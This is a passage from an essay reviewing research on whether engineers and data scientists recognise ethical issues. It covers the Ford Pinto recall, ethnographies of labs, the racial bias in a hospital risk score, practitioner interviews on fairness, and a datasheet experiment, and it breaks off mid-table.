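Incentives may also have influenced Gioia. An oil crisis had hurt sales of Ford's larger cars, layoffs were coming, and the Pinto was one of the few products suited to the market. He does not remember being "overtly influenced" by these pressures, but he almost certainly knew about them, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them.

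### The popular story of the Pinto

Most people know the Pinto as a story of deliberate greed. Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness* (1977), published in Mother Jones magazine, alleged that Ford delayed inexpensive improvements for years because an internal analysis had put a price on human life and found that the improvements would cost more than they saved. The calculation, which the magazine printed in *11 vs burn death* (1977), valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burnt vehicles at $700 each, or about $49.5 million in all. Changing 12.5 million cars and light trucks at $11 each would have cost $137 million.

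Gioia, citing Dowie, repeats these figures as Ford's reason for leaving the Pinto's tank unchanged. But the memo's heading refers to fuel leaks in rollover tests, and the memo does not deal with rear-end collisions. Ford staff wrote it in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, to argue against a proposed federal rule, and the figures covered vehicles from every manufacturer. Gioia's article therefore mixes what he saw at Ford with what he read afterwards, which is a reason for caution about the rest of his background on the car's design.

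The legal scholar Gary Schwartz challenged the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), and Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reproduces many of the figures. In the mid-1970s, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year per million cars in use, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general and 6.8 for all vehicles. Its overall death rate was slightly lower than the average for its class, but its rate of fatal rear-end fires, the accidents at issue, was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine, rather than its fuel tank, at the back.

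*Pinto Madness* put the number of burn deaths at 500 or more. The regulator counted 27 deaths up to mid-1977 in rear-end crashes followed by fire, but did not establish how many victims would have survived without the fire. These figures do not clear Ford. Schwartz rejected the label "firetrap" but still thought a jury could reasonably hold the company liable.

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, go further and argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. Separate parts of the company followed their routines, and the Pinto was the result. Crash testing was new, and engineers were still working out how to do it. Some thought the results inconclusive or the risks acceptable, while others kept their worries to themselves. Ford later adopted its own standard for rear-end collisions, which the Pinto met, so the recall office had an official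 reason to consider the car safe. The office's staff came to see leaking tanks as an unavoidable feature of small, light cars.

Gioia's theory that scripts led managers to overlook the danger fits this version better than the popular one, in which they knowingly traded lives for money. But this version does not independently confirm the theory, because Lee and Ermann rely on Gioia for much of their account of the recall office. They also draw on his later account, from 1996, in which he called the second meeting himself to persuade his colleagues that the tests showed a possible design flaw. In the 1992 article he mentions no such attempt. If the later version is right, he had recognised the danger by then and gave way to the group.

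Lee and Ermann also report a plain disagreement over where to put the fuel tank. Critics have often said that Ford should have put it above the axle. Harold MacDonald, the engineer in charge of the Pinto's design, thought that position more dangerous because it brought the fuel closer to the passengers and to sharp objects in the boot. MacDonald's father had died when the fuel tank of his Ford Model A exploded, so MacDonald presumably had both the concept of a fuel-tank fire and a reason to think about one.

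Schwartz's figures are a more serious problem for Gioia, who calls the Pinto's defect "retrospectively obvious" and asks how he could have missed it. If the car was only slightly worse than its rivals, the defect was not obvious, and a careful person who saw the moral side of the case might still have voted against a recall. That would leave much less for scripts to explain.

Part of his theory still holds. The recall criteria were about whether the Pinto was abnormal, and comparing it with other small cars answers that. The comparison does not show whether a cheap repair would save lives, or whether owners ought to know about the crash tests. Gioia does not mention anyone raising either question at the meetings. He may have forgotten or left it out, but if nobody raised them, the criteria had kept two ethical questions out of the discussion, however dangerous the car was.

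## Inside the laboratory: observers who listened for talk about ethics

Gioia wrote about his decisions at Ford almost 20 years after he made them. Ethnographers, who spend long periods with a group and write down what its members do and say, depend less on memory. They can also hear what engineers talk about before anyone asks them about ethics. But they must decide which conversations are about ethics, and researchers who have watched engineers and data scientists at work disagree about that.

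### What the builders of expert systems counted as work

In the 1980s and 1990s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied academic laboratories that built expert systems. *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* defines an expert system as an AI program meant to give expert-level solutions to complex problems. Many of these programs apply IF–THEN rules, such as "if a patient has certain symptoms, then a certain disease is likely."

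To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, interviewed an expert and turned the expert's reasoning into rules. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student paper by Roy, summarises what Forsythe noticed about this process. The engineers thought it was obvious what knowledge was and assumed the expert carried all of it in their head. They relied on interviews, usually with a single expert, although people often cannot describe everything they know how to do.

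Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, reports that Forsythe also found that when the engineers described their own jobs, they kept the word "work" for "real AI", by which they meant building systems. They wrote grant applications, went to meetings and interviewed experts, but did not count any of this as real work. They also did not count the women who worked as secretaries and administrators as members of "the lab".

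Susan Leigh Star had already argued that computer scientists "delete the social", giving technical concerns priority over social ones in design. Forsythe extended the phrase to culture. In her view, the engineers also left themselves out, as though knowledge passed from the expert into the program without anyone selecting or interpreting it. *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection of her essays published after her death in 1997, connects these omissions with the way the programs failed. An expert system could do well within its field and badly just outside it, which its builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff". They considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought their unexamined assumptions were partly responsible.

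This is only indirect evidence about ethics, because Forsythe was studying work and knowledge. Her engineers knew that they regularly went to meetings and interviewed experts, and they complained that the interviews were boring, but they left these tasks out when they described their work. This is the same habit as technical/social dualism. Engineers could also leave ethics out of such a description and still think about it.

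Roy objects that Forsythe's informants were a narrow group. Other AI researchers of the time wrote openly that any way of representing knowledge is a stand-in that leaves things out. Roy suspects that the knowledge engineers had a narrow idea of knowledge because their software accepted only formal rules. If so, engineers' categories may depend as much on their current tools as on their profession, and could change when the tools do.

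Widder found a similar ranking of tasks in 75 interviews with researchers, developers and activists between 2021 and 2023. When he asked which tasks they saw as a chore, the most common answer was the paperwork for releasing a new system. This included ethics questionnaires and model cards, which are short documents describing an AI model and its limits. One engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out the release steps for one product, and her colleagues left them to her from then on. But people who complain about an ethics questionnaire have already been prompted to think about ethics. Their complaint suggests that they think ethics is unimportant or somebody else's job, or perhaps just that they dislike forms.

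### Three months without a discussion of ethics

Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019) call *Ethics as a rare bird* "the story of a failed research project". They planned to learn how a university engineering laboratory worked, analyse how its members made ethical decisions together, and then try to improve those decisions. They never reached the last stage because they found no ethical discussions to analyse.

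The laboratory worked mainly on materials and mechanical engineering and had about 70 members, from undergraduates to the professor who ran it. It seemed a good place to hear people talk. One morning the professor, on his way to get coffee, asked a student how his work was going, and the student opened a file to show him something interesting. People nearby got up to look, and soon they were discussing what the results meant, with jokes and personal stories mixed in. Conversations like this happened almost every day.

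One researcher observed the laboratory between late September and mid-December. She came for two to three hours every day in the first week, then once a week at varying times, and also attended some scheduled meetings and training sessions. She recorded 19 activities, two of them on video. Nobody brought up engineering ethics in any of them.

Several of the projects gave people an obvious reason to talk about ethics. One team was developing an electrical device that would exchange signals with a patient's nervous system. The team knew it would eventually have to test the device on people, but did not discuss this, or what the device might cost patients, in front of the observer. Its members talked a great deal about how to make doctors understand the device, because they worried that poor understanding would hamper the collaboration. At another meeting, doctors and engineers presented an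 idea for gene editing. The audience asked many questions about the technology and its uses, but none about how someone might misuse it.

The lack of talk about ethics is striking, but the observer came only once a week and missed most of what people said. For safety reasons, she also had little access to two of the laboratory's rooms. Lee and colleagues accept that members may have discussed ethics privately, among people they trusted. The device team may also have expected to deal with ethics later, when it applied for the ethics board approval that universities generally require for experiments on people.

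### Asking the members

The researchers then tried two ways of drawing out the talk about ethics that they had not overheard. They took one from Socio-Technical Integration Research, in which a social scientist joins a laboratory, usually for about 12 weeks, and repeatedly asks its members to explain their decisions. Lee and colleagues shortened this to one interview with each of 15 volunteers, asking what they were doing, why, how else they could do it, and who might be affected.

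Everyone interviewed could describe their project in detail. When asked why they did it, six gave personal reasons, such as finding the topic fascinating, and others wanted to make a particular material or gain experience. When asked about alternatives, most gave no answer or said there were hardly any. They said their work might affect researchers, funders, companies and consumers, and a few mentioned patients or medicine. One said they had never thought about the social implications of professional ethics. When the interviewer steered them towards ethics, most said their work would eventually help people.

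Lee and colleagues conclude that none of the engineers mentioned ethical considerations such as harm or people's rights. They report that only one interviewee raised ethics unprompted, a business associate who was helping to start a company. Yet their summary of the answers includes another person who saw few alternatives "because of ethical limitation in implanting device in the body". That person may have said so only after a further question. If not, one of the 15 had recognised the issue that the device team seemed to ignore, and the researchers did not count it.

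Their other method was a group discussion. They first sent the whole laboratory a survey about values, engineers' responsibility and the social effects of engineering, and then invited six influential members to talk about the results for an hour. Four were doctoral students, one was a research professor and one was a senior engineer. A facilitator brought up survey answers and asked the group what they thought, without offering opinions.

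The six took part readily and talked about ethics as seriously as members had talked about technical problems. They agreed that engineers often cannot be held responsible for a project's results, because engineers receive only the information they need for their own part and never see "the full picture". In their view, responsibility therefore belongs to the managers who make the final decision. They also said that working for a company implies approval of its aims, so choosing an employer may be the only ethical decision that really matters.

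The survey may have encouraged these answers. Three of its five statements about engineers' responsibility for harm said that engineers are not responsible and gave a reason. One reason was that governments, companies and the legal system should check a product's effects. The argument about missing information fits a large company better than this laboratory, where the six led projects and presumably knew what those projects were for. But half of them had worked in industry and may have been thinking of their work there.

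Lee and colleagues infer that the members cared about ethics but did not recognise occasions to discuss it in their daily work. The members' willingness to talk once somebody asked supports the idea that they lacked a cue. But what they said in the discussion suggests more strongly that they saw ethics as someone else's job. If they already believed that managers were responsible for a project's consequences, they had little reason to discuss those consequences over coffee, even if they noticed them.

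The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because the prompted discussion was about engineers in general. Nobody asked the device team what worried them about testing the device on patients. An immediate, detailed answer would have been strong evidence that they had already thought about it.

### Ethical deliberation under technical names

*Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice* (Barocas and boyd, 2017, *Communications of the ACM*) raises a more fundamental objection to studies like this one. It argues that data scientists deliberate about ethics all the time but rarely call it that, so critics who listen for the word do not hear it and conclude that data scientists are careless or ignorant.

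Their examples come from ordinary parts of the job. Someone working with incomplete data has to ask how it was collected and whether it covers everyone it should. Before releasing a model, a team must decide how many errors it can tolerate and whether it could defend that number. Some methods make more accurate predictions but are harder to explain, so the team must also decide when an explanation is worth a loss of accuracy. Data scientists discuss all this as part of being good at their job, but when interviewers asked directly about "ethics", many replied "this is not my area".

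Barocas and boyd think that reply mostly shows that "ethics" sounds to engineers like a separate activity, added on top of the technical work, though an observer could take it as evidence that engineers assign ethics to someone else. One of Barocas and boyd's interviewees was clearly thinking about fairness, whatever he called it, when he was trying to decide whether his model should include people's gender. Including it would let him check the model for gender bias, but leaving it out would let him say that gender had played no part.

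Outsiders can also assume that developers have overlooked fairness when they actually disagree about what it requires. Some American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled high-risk. The company that made the score replied that it predicted reoffending equally accurately for both groups. Researchers later showed that in most situations a score cannot be equally accurate for two groups and also make each kind of error equally often in both. A developer who chose equal accuracy might therefore have thought carefully about fairness and reached a different conclusion from ProPublica.

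Barocas and boyd rely on interviews in which data scientists were partly defending themselves against criticism. Neff, Tanweer and colleagues, in *Critique and Contribute* (2017), offer better evidence because they watched people work. Two of them spent more than two years inside a large academic data science initiative and collected 100 interviews and about 2,450 pages of notes. The other two belonged to a team that spent more than 313 hours following three engineers who model the energy use of buildings.

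One group in the initiative was analysing records from prepaid bus and train cards to find out whether the transit agency served different communities equally well. But the agency had designed the card system to collect payments, so the records left out everybody who paid cash. The researchers realised that poorer passengers might be more likely to pay cash, and that an analysis based on the cards could make existing biases worse. One of them described the task as "making the data less terrible" by showing the agency "who's not in the data". An observer listening only for the word "ethics" could easily have recorded this as a conversation about data quality.

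Another group wanted to build a route planner for wheelchair users with OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. The map treated pavements as attributes of streets, so software could not plan a route along them. The group set out to change this standard. They interviewed wheelchair users, read hundreds of pages of old discussions and realised that they had not considered people with impaired vision. At each decision they discussed whose needs the new standard would represent.

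These cases show that people can deliberate about ethics in technical language, but not how often they do. Both groups had chosen projects with a social purpose, and Neff and colleagues acknowledge that the teams they studied had unusual autonomy and that many worked far from commercial pressure. They also say that the OpenStreetMap group's level of awareness may not be typical.

Some of the other work they describe took just as much care with data but raised no obvious ethical issue. An oceanographer found a sudden jump in measurements combined from dozens of voyages. She traced it to one cruise on which somebody had changed an instrument's sensitivity. She corrected for the change and arranged for future cruises to record such changes automatically. She was conscientious, but she did not need to think about anybody's rights or welfare to do this. Asking where data came from takes the same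 skill in both cases, but it becomes ethical deliberation only when the answer matters because of its effect on people.

Without that distinction, every trade-off with consequences for users would count as ethical deliberation. The developer with the 72-hour cache would be deliberating about ethics too, and nobody could fail to recognise an ethical issue. Barocas and boyd do not go that far, and they accept that data scientists may be unprepared for all the issues their work raises and that the informal networks they turn to for advice are often inadequate.

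The objection has some force against the rare-bird study. Lee and colleagues say ethics happens whenever values become relevant to a decision, so some of what their observer heard might qualify. A surgeon who misunderstands an implanted device could injure someone, so the team's efforts to teach doctors how it worked may have been partly about patients' safety, although the researchers report that the team did this because it feared for the collaboration. It is harder to find unspoken ethical concerns in the gene-editing meeting, unless some of the questions about applications were really about misuse.

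### What student teams showed without saying

Earlier research by the same group suggests that engineers may understand more than they put into words. Lee, Grohman and colleagues (2016), in *The Roles of Implicit Understanding of Engineering Ethics in Student Teams' Discussion*, followed undergraduate teams through their final-year design projects. Each team filled in a worksheet that asked them to identify ethical issues in their design and how they might deal with them. The researchers filmed ten teams' discussions, which lasted 20 to 40 minutes.

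The researchers identified a team's explicit understanding from its statements and arguments. To identify its implicit understanding, they annotated the transcript with pauses, gestures and their interpretation of what the speakers meant. Most teams took full responsibility for technical matters but hesitated over social effects. The researchers then examined two teams whose explicit and implicit understanding clearly differed, one working on a sound-effect sabre and the other on a "smart recipe cart". In both teams, the implicit understanding covered more of the design's social implications. In one it was a quick intuitive judgment, and in the other it consisted of feelings that guided the discussion.

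This supports the objection up to a point, since a transcript of the teams' arguments alone would have made them look less aware than they were. But both teams' conclusions followed their narrower, explicit understanding, and whatever they sensed about the wider effects of their designs had little influence. An engineer could be uneasy about something and still leave it out of a decision because the unease never becomes an argument that colleagues can answer.

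The researchers picked these two teams because of the discrepancy, so these cases do not show how common it is. A team designing a helmet display for motorcyclists, for example, had a narrow explicit understanding, and its members were defensive about the product. Pauses and gestures are also easy to misread, especially for researchers who expect to find meaning in them. The worksheet already included an instruction to look for ethical issues, so the students' reactions do not show what they would have noticed on their own.

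### What an observer would need to record

The transit-card project cannot settle the disagreement, because missing the cash passengers was both a flaw in the data and a possible injustice. Even a team that cared only about accuracy would have had reason to look for them. An observer would learn more from decisions in which technical and ethical reasons favour different choices. If the cash passengers were so few that leaving them out barely affected the results, a team that still wanted to know who they were would be thinking about fairness. A team that lost interest would probably have been thinking only about data quality. For the neural device, a useful case would be a design that gave a clearer signal but was harder for a surgeon to remove.

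The observer would need a full recording of how the team made such a decision, including the options it considered and the reasons members gave for each. Field notes are too selective, because an observer who expects no discussion of ethics may not write down an argument about signal quality that is also about patients. The record should include messages, design documents and any application to an ethics board, in case the discussion took place there. The observer should also find out what each member knew about how surgeons remove the device.

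People other than the observer, ideally including at least one engineer and one person trained in ethics, should then classify the recordings separately. They could count a passage as ethical deliberation if someone gives an effect on other people as a reason for or against an option, whatever words the speaker uses. This rule would include the transit-card discussion but not the oceanographer's. It would include the talk about teaching doctors only if somebody had mentioned harm to patients.

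Interviews would help explain why engineers did not mention the remaining concerns. An engineer asked about the difficulty of removing the device might say that it had not occurred to them, that surgeons deal with that, or that the clearer signal was worth it for the patient. Each answer supports a different explanation, and the recording would show whether the engineer had given the same reason at the time. Researchers would have to hold the interviews after the decision, so that their questions did not prompt the discussion.

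## A health-care risk score: bias that looks like a modelling choice

Many American hospitals offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, such as a dedicated nurse and more doctor's appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who are likely to benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used products and found that it gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. The researchers had access to the software's inputs and scores and to the patients' medical records, but nobody had watched the software's developers at work.

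The software gave each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme. The researchers compared scores with health for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

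The software used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, treatments and costs, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year. Race was not an input. The developers deliberately chose cost as a proxy for illness, whereas in Gogoll's insurance example the census data became a proxy for race by accident.

### Why an accurate prediction was unfair

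Sick people generally cost more to treat, so predicted cost seems a sensible way to find them, but it stops working when one group receives less care than another for the same illness.

Suppose treating a white patient costs $2,500 a year for each chronic condition, but treating a Black patient costs only $2,000, because Black patients see specialists less often. A white patient with four conditions will cost $10,000, and a Black patient with the same four will cost $8,000. Software can predict both costs correctly without knowing anyone's race, because last year's spending is a good guide to this year's. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, a white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. The cost predictions are correct, but it is a mistake to treat care that a patient did not receive as a sign of good health.

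The real patients showed the same pattern. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but their emergency visits and dialysis cost more, which suggests that some received care only once they were very ill. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, child care and inflexible jobs, and to discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

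The result can also be put in symbols. Let R be the risk score, C the patient's actual cost and H the number of chronic conditions, and let E[C | R, Black] stand for the average cost of Black patients with a given score. The researchers found that:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

The first line means that the score was calibrated for cost, so patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, whatever their race. The second line means that the score was not calibrated for health.

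### Changing what the software predicts

To measure the size of the problem, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could have done this in practice, because the simulation used health information that became available only after the software had scored the patients.

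A more practical test was to change the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different label and none with race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Proportion of Black patients |
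|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive and sick patients, yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the third. Data scientists call the choice between such labels "problem formulation", which means turning a vague aim like "find the patients who need help" into something a computer can predict. This choice determined who got help, even though it looks like an ordinary technical step.

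One purpose of these programmes is to save money, which they do mainly by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on things like primary care. Even a team that cared only about the hospital's budget would therefore have had a good reason to predict avoidable cost (the middle row) instead of total cost, and this would also have helped Black patients. As with the transit cards, technical and ethical reasons favoured the same change, so making it would not have shown that the team was thinking about fairness.

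Doctors made many of the final decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own patient records. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The new version was still a trial when the paper appeared, and the manufacturer had not yet put it on the market.

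### What the developers may have been thinking

The study does not show what the developers thought, because it contains no developer interviews, emails or design documents. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable and suggest that the bias was inadvertent, which may well be true, but they offer no evidence about anyone's intentions.

An interpretive deficit is one plausible explanation. Predicting cost was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools. A developer whose model predicted cost well would have seen nothing odd in the results and had no reason to look further.

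However, Gogoll's definition covers only people who already have the relevant facts. Health researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care at the same level of need. If the developers had never seen this research, they lacked information, and the case is closer to what Gogoll calls dispersal. The manufacturer could evidently compare its scores by race, because it did so after the researchers contacted it. It is unknown whether anyone had thought of doing so before.

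The decision to leave race out suggests that somebody had considered discrimination, or perhaps only that the company was following legal advice or industry habit. According to Omar, in *Unabashed Bias*, the manufacturer publicly defended the software's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure that underserved patients received effective care. It may have been passing the problem to someone else, or there may have been real disagreement about what the product was for. But a company's statement after bad publicity is poor evidence of what its engineers believed years earlier. The manufacturer's willingness to work on a correction is also ambiguous, since a company that had overlooked the problem might have cooperated, and so might one that was protecting its reputation.

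A record of the labels the team considered, and why it rejected all but cost, would be much more useful. If the team never discussed an alternative to cost, the likely explanation would be a missing cue. If it discussed predicting illness but rejected the idea because hospitals wanted to buy cost predictions, incentives would explain more of the choice.

### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its errors tend to go in one direction, so that they do not cancel out over many cases. In everyday speech, bias usually means an unjust disadvantage. A system can have either kind without the other. Software that overestimated every patient's costs by a tenth would be statistically biased, but it would still rank patients in the same order, so the same people would get into the programme.

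A team checking the health-care score for statistical bias would have compared predicted with actual costs in each group and found little to correct. At the median score, Black patients had actual costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The team could have removed these differences by raising Black patients' scores a little. But an adjustment for a cost difference of about 4% in the top group would not have corrected the much larger difference in health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The team could then have reported truthfully that its cost predictions were free of racial bias, while sicker Black patients continued to miss out on extra care.

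Changing the label brings the two meanings closer together. The same scores contain a large systematic error when measured against illness instead of cost, and a team can reduce that error with ordinary statistical methods. Obermeyer and colleagues got their figure of 84% this way. But someone must first decide that illness is the right thing to measure, and they cannot make that decision using statistics.

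Some injustice would remain even then. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed illnesses, so the new label might still underestimate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. Even a perfect prediction of illness would not remove the barriers that kept Black patients from getting care.

A 2020 article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's data science course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, describes a similar problem with loans. A lender might approve reliable borrowers with and without disabilities at the same rate, which meets a common standard of fairness. But if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay a loan, so fewer will count as reliable. The lender's figures would look fair because they leave out this earlier discrimination. Kusner and Loftus recommend that developers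 work with social scientists and the people affected to draw up a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. For the health-care score, the diagram would show access to care between illness and cost, and somebody might then have asked whether access was equal.

### How two groups of disciplines define fairness

Software researchers have a concept of fairness close to the one needed here. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from fields such as sociology, law and communication. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in a system's results. Nineteen also described it as a formal property of the system that engineers can specify and test. Of the 25 other articles, 23 treated fairness as a social and political matter that depends on history and on who holds power.

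The second group of authors often ask questions that a test of results leaves out, such as why a group was at a disadvantage before the software existed, or whether anyone should build the system. The first group's definition would have been enough to find the problem with the health-care score, if somebody had applied it to illness. The second group's approach would have made it more natural to ask why Black patients cost less.

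Valença and de Souza Santos may overstate the contrast because of how they selected articles. They looked for articles from the human sciences that examined the social effects of algorithms or criticised engineers' approaches to fairness, so it is unsurprising that these articles were critical. Many of the software reviews also included the caveat that statistical methods do not address the causes of discrimination.

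They use the word "fairness" rather broadly in one example. Armed groups in Rio de Janeiro killed several Uber drivers after navigation software sent the drivers through areas those groups controlled. Valença and de Souza Santos argue that no fairness metric would have caught this. They are probably right, but an engineer could reasonably call it a safety failure and take it just as seriously. The comparison is also between publications, so it does not show what working engineers have read or what they think about when they choose a label.

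### What practitioners say when someone asks

Interviews come closer to that. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) is based on interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Most answered an open call on LinkedIn. The invitation did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people interested in the subject. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average and covered what fairness meant to participants, how their teams measured it and what happened when it conflicted with other goals.

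Eleven participants measured fairness with standard performance metrics, such as accuracy, the proportion of cases a model gets right. (One table in the paper gives 16, but the text and main results table give 11.) Another 12 reported little or no evaluation of fairness, and only three used metrics designed to measure it. High accuracy can conceal very unequal treatment. If one group makes up 90% of patients, and a model is right for 95% of that group but only 60% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 91.5%.

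When fairness competed with functional features (what the software is supposed to do), 16 participants put the features first, and five put fairness first or gave it equal weight. Sixteen also said fairness played no part in decisions about performance, usability or deadlines, while four treated it as a core value.

The interviews may have influenced some of these findings. Participants who did not know what fairness meant received a definition and an example, so their later answers do not show what they would have noticed at work. People also tend to exaggerate their concern for things that sound virtuous, so the low priority that many gave to fairness is more believable.

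Most of the 26 participants worked in teams of four to twelve, and large companies with specialist ethics staff may be different. Boufaied and colleagues found no clear differences by role, experience or region and conclude that the problem is industry-wide, but the sample is too small to rule out such differences.

Some participants also had little reason to think about discrimination. One wanted a traffic model to work equally well on every type of road. An AI researcher with ten years' experience defined fairness as working equally well across regions, whatever the weather or the quality of the data. The same researcher called fairness "the last priority" and "a cherry on top of the cake", but the remark may have been partly about performance in different weather. Still, a model that works badly in remote regions could put the people who live there at a disadvantage.

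*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that appeared online in June 2026, reports interviews with people who knew much more about the subject. Malone-Gawu gives the number of participants as nine, although a table lists ten. Participants had at least three years' experience in AI and included consultants, company founders and a strategist for "inclusive AI". They traced bias to historical inequality, to design assumptions that exclude people, and to organisations that value speed over reflection. Many said their organisations rarely enforced ethical standards, and some described strong personal ethics but little power to act on them.

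These participants understood the concept of bias, but Malone-Gawu chose them for their experience and found some of them through other participants. Malone-Gawu's questions were about how AI systems become biased, not whether they are. The dissertation also starts from the assumption that bias has social as well as technical causes, so its conclusion that technical corrections are not enough is unsurprising. It is useful mainly as evidence that people can understand the problem well and still describe deadlines and weak enforcement as obstacles.

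### Missing concepts and low priorities

The best evidence that some practitioners lack the concept of fairness comes from two participants in the study by Boufaied and colleagues. A computer vision specialist said "first time I hear about fairness", and an AI researcher said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The researcher gave much fuller answers after the interviewer explained what fairness meant, as one would expect if the concept had been missing. But both participants may have known the idea under another name. Many participants were not native English speakers, and someone who has never heard "fairness" used about software may still object to a system that works badly for women.

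One engineer who worked in Ecuador, for example, noticed that the team's model kept making mistakes about Black people there because its face data came from the United States. The team tried to balance its data, yet the engineer said "we don't measure fairness" and described performance as the main concern. The engineer had recognised unequal treatment and was trying to reduce it, but treated it as a problem with the data, much as Barocas and boyd would predict.

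Other answers are more clearly about priorities. A data science manager had designed documents that broke results down by gender, age and region, and used several fairness metrics, but said that fairness would lose out unless someone made it an explicit product requirement. More training in fairness would do little for this team, but a requirement from the client or senior management might help a lot.

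People can care about fairness and still confuse it with overall performance. A professor of computer science who worked on health-care projects treated fairness as a core value and knew how to compare error rates between groups, but also named a general performance score as a main fairness metric. The 11 who relied on performance metrics probably include people who confused fairness with accuracy, people who had no data on the groups in question and people who used whatever numbers they already had.

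The count of 16 participants who put features first also mixes people describing their own views with people describing what their clients wanted. Boufaied and colleagues separately counted three more participants as neglecting fairness altogether. One of them, a developer, said that the project had no fairness requirement, "so there wasn't a trade off". This is weak evidence that the developer gave fairness a low priority, because they may never have weighed it against features. The remark is equally consistent with nothing having prompted them to consider fairness.

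Even the data science manager might not have caught the problem in the health-care score. The manager used calibration by group, among other metrics, to check whether predictions match outcomes equally well for different groups. This check would have shown almost no problem with the score's cost predictions. The manager would have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, and the interview questions did not cover how teams choose what to predict.

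## Three experiments on what makes engineers notice

Interviews rarely show whether an engineer weighed fairness and set it aside or never thought of it, because the interviewer has already brought it up. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment in which they give a prompt to randomly chosen engineers and compare them with the rest. Three experiments published between 2018 and 2021 did this, but they measured different things: whether engineers noticed an ethical issue, what they said they would do about a dilemma, and how biased their finished software was.

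### A datasheet for a face-recognition project

In July 2020, Boyd asked 23 people who worked with machine learning to plan a project while thinking aloud. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The participants received 171 photographs, described as a random sample from a larger set, and had 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use them.

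Boyd had planted several ethical problems. About 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed people who looked white, so software trained on them might work badly for everyone else. The people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to this use, and neither had the shoppers on camera. The chain also wanted to act against people for what they might be about to do.

Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet, a document that describes a dataset's origin, contents and suitable uses. This one said that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them might not have consented. The other 12 received only the project description and the photographs.

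Afterwards, Boyd asked participants seven increasingly direct questions. Early ones were about their plan and what the resulting model would be useful for. Boyd asked whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues only in the last question.

| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 | 11 |
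| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| Never | 1 | 0 | |

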